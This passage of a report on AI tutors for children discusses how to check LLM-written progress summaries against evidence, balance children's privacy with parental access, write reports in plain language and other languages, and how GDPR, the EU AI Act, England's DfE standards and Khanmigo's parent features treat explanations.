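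### Checking a summary sentence by sentence

If a language model writes the summary, each sentence is a new claim about the child. The model can invent something or leave out the fact that matters most. One way to check is to have the software attach the relevant transcript line or stored record to every sentence, so that someone can compare the two. Here is how that might work for a faulty summary of the girl's week:

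| Sentence in the summary | Evidence attached | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "She got seven exercises right." | The exercise log lists seven correct answers | Correct |
| "She found it hard to add fractions with different bottom numbers." | Both exercises she got wrong were of this kind | Reasonable, but based on two exercises |
| "She lost patience with the tutor." | She asked why it didn't just give her the answer | Invented, since the line doesn't show how she felt |
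| "She is behind because she adds the bottom numbers." | She typed 4/6 | The mistake is real, but it isn't why the report called her behind |

The error in the last sentence is the hardest to catch, because the transcript line shows her making that mistake. To check a stated reason, the company has to look at the rule that produced the label. It could also recalculate the score with both wrong answers counted as right. That would give 9 out of 20, or 45%, and the report would still label her behind.

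All four sentences also leave out the 11 unopened exercises. Checking each sentence against its evidence would not reveal this, because that check covers only what the summary includes. The company needs a second check against a list of facts every summary must include, such as the number of unopened exercises and the reason for any label.

A program can check the numbers and confirm that a cited line exists. A person or another language model has to judge whether the line supports the sentence, and either can make mistakes. The father can do some of this checking himself if each sentence links to its evidence.

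The company should also measure how often its summaries are wrong. Teachers could check a random sample and count inventions and omissions separately. The errors that Lee, Kim and colleagues found in GPT-3's simplifications can't be used to estimate this rate, because summarising a week of lessons is a different task. Even if only 2% of sentences were wrong, a family that received five sentences a week for 40 weeks would read about four false statements about their child in a year.

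### What a child can keep private

The father has good reasons to want the whole transcript. He is responsible for his daughter, and a summary can leave out the one exchange he needs to see. Driscoll and colleagues cite a Common Sense Media survey in which 64% of parents didn't know that their teenager had used generative AI. One mother in Xie and colleagues' study learned during the session that her child had got around her monitoring and used AI to outline school essays.

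The girl has reasons to want some privacy. If she knows that her father will read every wrong answer, she may avoid hard exercises, as some RiPPLE users did, or stop asking questions that make her feel foolish. Older children may also need to ask about something they aren't ready to discuss at home. For this reason, some parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study wanted to reduce detailed monitoring as children grew up. Others thought constant access might be intrusive but still considered it necessary for safety.

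These studies contain much more evidence about parents' views than children's. Driscoll and colleagues didn't interview children. Xie and colleagues included children, but parents dominated the discussions, and only one parent asked unprompted whether their child wanted them to see the conversation log. According to Stanford SCALE's summary, Shouli, Barthwal and colleagues found that young people prioritise autonomy while parents emphasise protection.

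Parents expect to supervise AI use less closely as their children get older. In Driscoll and colleagues' interviews, parents of younger children were more likely to ask for full transcripts, while parents of older ones tended to prefer alerts. Most of the Chinese families expected to use AI with their children or supervise them closely at ages 7 to 9, and many planned to move from shared to supervised use at around 12. Some expected to allow independent use by the middle of junior high school, and others not until college.

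Driscoll and colleagues propose making privacy the default. Parents would have to give a reason for seeing more, their access would be temporary, and the child would know about it. They didn't test this arrangement, and it could be too slow in an emergency. For ordinary maths practice, a summary with linked evidence is a workable compromise. The father of a ten-year-old could open the lines that support a claim about her without reading the rest of the conversation. A seven-year-old's parent might sit beside the child instead, and a 14-year-old could read the report first and add her own comment. Whatever the family chooses, the tutor should tell the child what her parents can see. A guardian may have a legal right to see more of the records than the family's arrangement allows.

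### Reports in plain words and other languages

Most of the parents in Kannan and colleagues' experiment were white, and almost all were fluent in English. In an earlier study by the same group, parents who had no college degree and were not native English speakers struggled with every kind of information in a score report, including the basic facts. A short note about uncertainty may not help a parent who can't follow the rest of the report.

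Simpler writing may help, although the evidence is about parents' opinions. In *Parent Perspectives on Psychological Evaluation Reports*, 38 parents compared two kinds of report by a school psychologist about fictional children. They described the traditional reports, written at college level, as difficult and disempowering. They found the other reports, written at middle-school level with the scores moved to an appendix, easier to understand. The tutor's report could likewise start with "She didn't open 11 exercises" and put the chart at the end.

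Some families don't receive reports in a language they read well. *Do not put red with our children*, a study of Somali parents in Minnesota, notes that their community doesn't have equal access to state test reports in its main language. If the tutor reports only in English, a child from such a family might have to translate the news that she is behind, and she would have a reason to soften it.

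Machine translation would be quicker, but it could introduce further errors, such as changing "did not open" to "could not do". A company that builds its explanations from fixed sentences can pay a translator to check each sentence once, then insert the week's numbers. It could also offer a recording for parents who find reading difficult.

A parent may read well and still know little about AI. *Adapting AI to the Moment* (2026) found that parents with low AI literacy stuck to fixed ways of using AI during conversations with their children, while parents who knew more switched between its functions. It also warns that continuous explanations could overload parents and interrupt the conversation. The father needs an explanation when the tutor calls his daughter "behind", but not for every hint. To understand that explanation, he has to know how the report counts unopened exercises, which he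 can learn without knowing anything about language models.

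## What the law requires and what tutors on sale show

The company could tell the father why the report calls his daughter "behind". Whether he has a right to an explanation depends on where the family lives, who runs the tutor and what happens to the girl because of the report. The main EU and UK rules give families some rights over a child's data and over serious decisions about her schooling, but hardly any over a tutor's everyday replies.

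### A child's data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018 to organisations that handle personal data. The girl's wrong answers are personal data if the company can link them to her, and so is the tutor's estimate of her skill. Article 12 requires the company to explain in clear and plain language how it uses her data, particularly when it is addressing a child, so a ten-year-old should be able to follow the tutor's privacy notice. But the notice covers what data the company collects and why, so she would not learn from it why the tutor asked about the bottom numbers.

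Her father could get further with Article 15, which lets people obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. The right belongs to the girl, and national rules affect when a parent can use it for her. The copy might show that 11 exercises she never opened were marked incorrect. He would then have found the report's fault without anyone explaining it. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected, but the company might reply that "behind" is an opinion, not a fact.

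The GDPR is stricter about automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine takes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Someone facing such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22, in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that a what-if explanation, showing how different data would have changed the result, might be sufficient. In this report's terms, the explanation has to be faithful as well as easy to follow.

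A hint is far from this kind of decision because it only delays an answer. If school software put the girl in a lower maths class and no teacher reviewed the decision, Article 22 would probably apply. The decision would not be solely automated if a teacher read the report and weighed it against her classwork before moving her.

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), a set of product safety standards for schools in England, summarises suppliers' relevant duties under the UK's version of the GDPR. Children should be able to understand the privacy notice, and people should receive meaningful information about automated decision-making, including its likely consequences for them. The department also refers suppliers to the children's code, which the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote for online services. Under the code, a service should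 tell children clearly if someone is monitoring them. The code also recommends testing whether children understand how a service uses their data. A company could easily test whether they understand the tutor's reasons for its responses too, but the code does not require it to.

### When a tutor counts as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Annex III list of such systems, as amended in July 2026. One of the four education entries covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process" in schools and other institutions. Another covers systems that assess what level of education a person will receive. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*,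 education is on the list because such systems may determine the course of someone's schooling and career.

Read literally, the entry on learning outcomes could include nearly every tutor that a school uses, because a tutor marks an answer and then uses the result to choose what comes next. The Commission's examples are narrower. It counts a learning assistant as high-risk if it writes a report at the end of each unit and teachers use those reports to help decide grades. It excludes a language app that people choose to use, a pronunciation tool whose feedback only the pupil uses, and a learning companion for neurodivergent students that adjusts their materials and pace and informs the teacher's instruction. The companion steers learning but has no part in grading, so high-risk status in these examples seems to depend on grading, a condition that doesn't appear in the Annex.

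On this reading, the father's weekly report is outside the high-risk class if only the family uses it, but it could be inside if the company sells it to schools as evidence for end-of-year marks. Whether the entry applies depends on how the company intends the system to be used, so a teacher consulting a report made for parents might not change its status.

The company might also claim an exemption under Article 6, which covers some systems that perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission's example is software that averages a pupil's marks. The tutor does similar arithmetic when it divides 7 by 20, but it also marks the girl's work itself and counts unopened exercises as ones she can't do, whereas the averaging software starts from marks a school has already given. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which roughly means using their personal data to evaluate them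 automatically, and a learner model seems to do this. A company that considers its system exempt must document its assessment and show it to the authorities on request, but Article 6 gives parents no right to read it.

A fixed rule could fall outside the Act. Bellas and colleagues quote its definition of an AI system, which covers a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Software that only divides 7 by 20 and compares the result with 50% arguably infers nothing. The Act might then not require the company to explain a label produced this way, even though it is the easiest kind to explain truthfully. The company would find this harder to argue if the label came from a learner model.

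The AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025) focuses on the education entries and criticizes their undefined terms and unclear scope. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples, but the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which have a section on evaluating learning outcomes, date from May.

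Schools and companies also have longer to prepare than the Act first allowed. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III start to apply, instead of 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT points out. Under them, a tutor in the EU already has to let the girl know that she is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't have to give her its reasons.

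### Where the right to an explanation stops

The AI Act includes a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for one when someone has taken a decision about her based on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She asks the deployer, which is the organisation using the system. The definition of a deployer in the Future of Life Institute's annotated text excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, so a parent who buys a tutor for use at home is not a deployer, though a school can be.

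The table applies these conditions to the girl. The last two rows are based on the assumption that the company intended schools to use the report this way.

| What happens | Could the family use Article 86? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor asks about the bottom numbers instead of showing the answer | No | No organisation has taken a decision, and the effect is tiny |
| Her father reads "behind" in a report he pays for at home | Almost certainly not | Nobody has decided anything because of it |
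| Her teacher reads the report and sets ten extra sums | Probably not | The effect is too small |
| Her school uses the report in her end-of-year mark | Possibly | It depends on how much the mark matters |
| Her school moves her to a lower maths class because of the report | Probably | The move could affect what she learns for years |

Even in the case in the last row, the family might not get the explanation it wants. The school must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It might write, "We moved her because of her last test and the tutor's report, and we gave them equal weight." That describes the system's role and arguably the main elements, but it wouldn't tell the father about the 11 unopened exercises.

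The European consumer organisation BEUC wants a more demanding reading. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. By that standard, the school would have to find out how the report's 35% was calculated, because the father can't dispute a number without knowing what went into it. This reading is more useful to him and gives the right a clear purpose, but the wording of Article 86 doesn't settle whether it is correct. The article also doesn't require the explanation to be in words that suit a child.

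Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. An AlgoSoc commentary written shortly before the Act's adoption questions how much the article adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but concludes that it could still be useful. In a school, for example, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions may not apply if a teacher makes the final decision, whereas Article 86 covers any decision based on the system's output.

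It is less clear when families can start using the right. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the rules on high-risk systems, but it applies only to those systems. A parent would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

Beyond this, the Act has no general rule that AI must be explainable, as Bellas and colleagues note. They treat it as a matter of ethics that a teacher be ready to tell pupils and parents why the class uses a particular AI tool. Whether the father learns who chose the tutor, and who decided what "behind" means, therefore depends mostly on the goodwill of the school and the company.

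### England's standards for AI in schools

The Department for Education's standards deal much more directly with what a tutor does. They are guidance for companies that supply schools and colleges in England. The department first published them in January 2025 and updated them in January 2026. They are not law, although some reflect legal duties, and they don't cover tutors sold only for home use.

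Under the standards, a tutor should begin with hints or partial steps, ask the pupil to try something before it explains, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. The girl's two-tries rule fits this well, but a tutor that only counts wrong answers may fall short, because typing 1/1 twice would hardly be a genuine attempt. If her tutor came from a school in England, a complete answer to "Who made that rule?" might include the government as well as the company.

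The clearest requirement to give a pupil a reason applies when a product blocks harmful or inappropriate content. The product should immediately tell the pupil why, in language suited to her age. The standards have no equivalent for a maths answer that the tutor holds back. Suppliers should also show that users can understand how their products make decisions, but the department doesn't specify what a ten-year-old should be able to understand.

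The department also wants products to describe what the system does rather than use I-statements such as "I think". That would change several of the explanations proposed for the girl. "I can show you the answer after two wrong tries" could become "This tutor shows the answer after two wrong tries, and you have had one." "I think you added the bottom numbers" could become "Your answer matches adding the bottom numbers." Neither change loses any information. The second rewording may be more accurate, because it describes what the software compared and doesn't suggest that it was thinking about her. Children were more eager to learn from a robot after hearing that it could think, so the plainer wording might also discourage unwarranted trust in the tutor.

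The standards come closest to requiring faithful explanations in a section on manipulation, which says a product should not mislead its users, flatter them or show unjustified confidence. "I could see you were nearly there" would break the rule against misleading. But the standards don't include a way to test whether a product's stated reasons are true.

They also don't require the records needed for such a test. A product should log what pupils type and what it replies, so the log for the girl's sum would contain "3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6" and "What do you notice about the bottom numbers?" It doesn't have to contain the two-tries rule or the diagnosis, so a company could keep complete logs and still be unable to say why its tutor replied as it did.

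Under the product safety standards, teachers should receive reports on how long each pupil uses a product and how often they get it to do their thinking, but the standards set out no such reports for parents. In April 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question what it was doing to ensure that parents knew about, and consented to, AI features in school platforms before primary pupils used them. Olivia Bailey (2026), replying for the department in *Primary Education*, referred to these standards.

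### What a family can see in Khanmigo

Khanmigo is an AI tutor from Khan Academy, a non-profit that provides online lessons. Khan Academy's *For parents* advertises it at $4 a month and promises that it "doesn't give answers" but helps children think problems through. A parent who reads this learns the general policy before paying. If the girl were using Khanmigo, this policy would partly explain why she got a question instead of 5/4.

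Parents can also read every conversation. Khan Academy's *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?* describes a full transcript with the child's questions, Khanmigo's replies and a red notice under any conversation that the moderation system has flagged. Khan Academy's *How do I view my students' Khanmigo chat history?* describes much the same view for teachers. The alerts and warnings in the table below come from Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?*

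| Feature | What the family would learn | What it would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | She typed 4/6 and Khanmigo replied with a question | Why it chose that question |
| Email alert to an adult | The moderation system flagged an exchange, with details | Anything about an ordinary maths reply |
| Warning that Khanmigo may be wrong | Mistakes are possible | Which replies are mistaken |
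| Description of an uploaded picture | What software thought the picture showed | What the picture actually showed |

To protect privacy, Khan Academy doesn't store the images that children upload. In their place, the transcript shows an icon and a short AI-written description. Suppose a girl photographs 3/4 + 1/2 and the software misreads it as 3/4 + 1/4. Khanmigo's next hint would make no sense for her sum, and the description might repeat the misreading, so her father would need the original worksheet to see what had gone wrong. Keeping less data about a child is reasonable, but here it also removes evidence needed to explain the tutor's response.

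Khan Academy explains one of its rules well. On its safety page, it says it limits each person's daily use of Khanmigo because it observed that long sessions could become repetitive or drift away from learning. An adult who had read the page could therefore give a real reason to a child who reached the limit. Khan Academy also promises a way to appeal or ask for a review, but it doesn't say whether the reply would include the reason for a particular response.

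Every child with access to Khanmigo receives a clear message that her parents can see her chats, as can her teacher and school administrators where relevant. The UK's children's code calls for this kind of notice. She could also ask Khanmigo why it held back an answer. The reply would be Khanmigo's own account of its behavior, and neither the chat history page nor the safety page mentions any check on whether such accounts are true.

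OpenAI's public account of ChatGPT's study mode has a similar limit. A family can use it to understand why study mode tends to ask questions, but not to determine whether the company's written instructions caused a particular reply.

### Clear reasons and true reasons

The rules are more explicit about clarity than about truth. The GDPR requires clear language, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires explanations to be clear and meaningful. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, whose third version appeared in 2025, lists transparency, explainability and accountability for children among its ten requirements. The guidance is addressed to governments and companies and isn't legally binding. It draws on consultations with experts and a study of children and caregivers in twelve countries.

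Requirements that an explanation be true are less common. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure actually applied, but only for automated decisions with serious effects. England's standards rule out misleading a pupil in any reply, but they are only guidance. Neither sets a test that a company must pass, such as removing the two-tries rule to see whether the tutor behaves differently.

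Product pages can't fill this gap because they show what a company offers, not whether it works. Khan Academy's pages on chat history and safety report no test of whether children understand the reasons Khanmigo gives or whether those reasons are true. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* explains 13 standards to schools, using the company's own spoken maths tutor, Skye, as an example of how a product can meet them. This is useful to a school choosing a tutor, but it is a supplier's account of its own product.

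A school could also ask any supplier how often the reason its tutor gives matches the rule or diagnosis that produced the reply, and how many ten-year-olds can predict what the tutor will do next after hearing that reason. England's standards do not require the supplier to have either figure.
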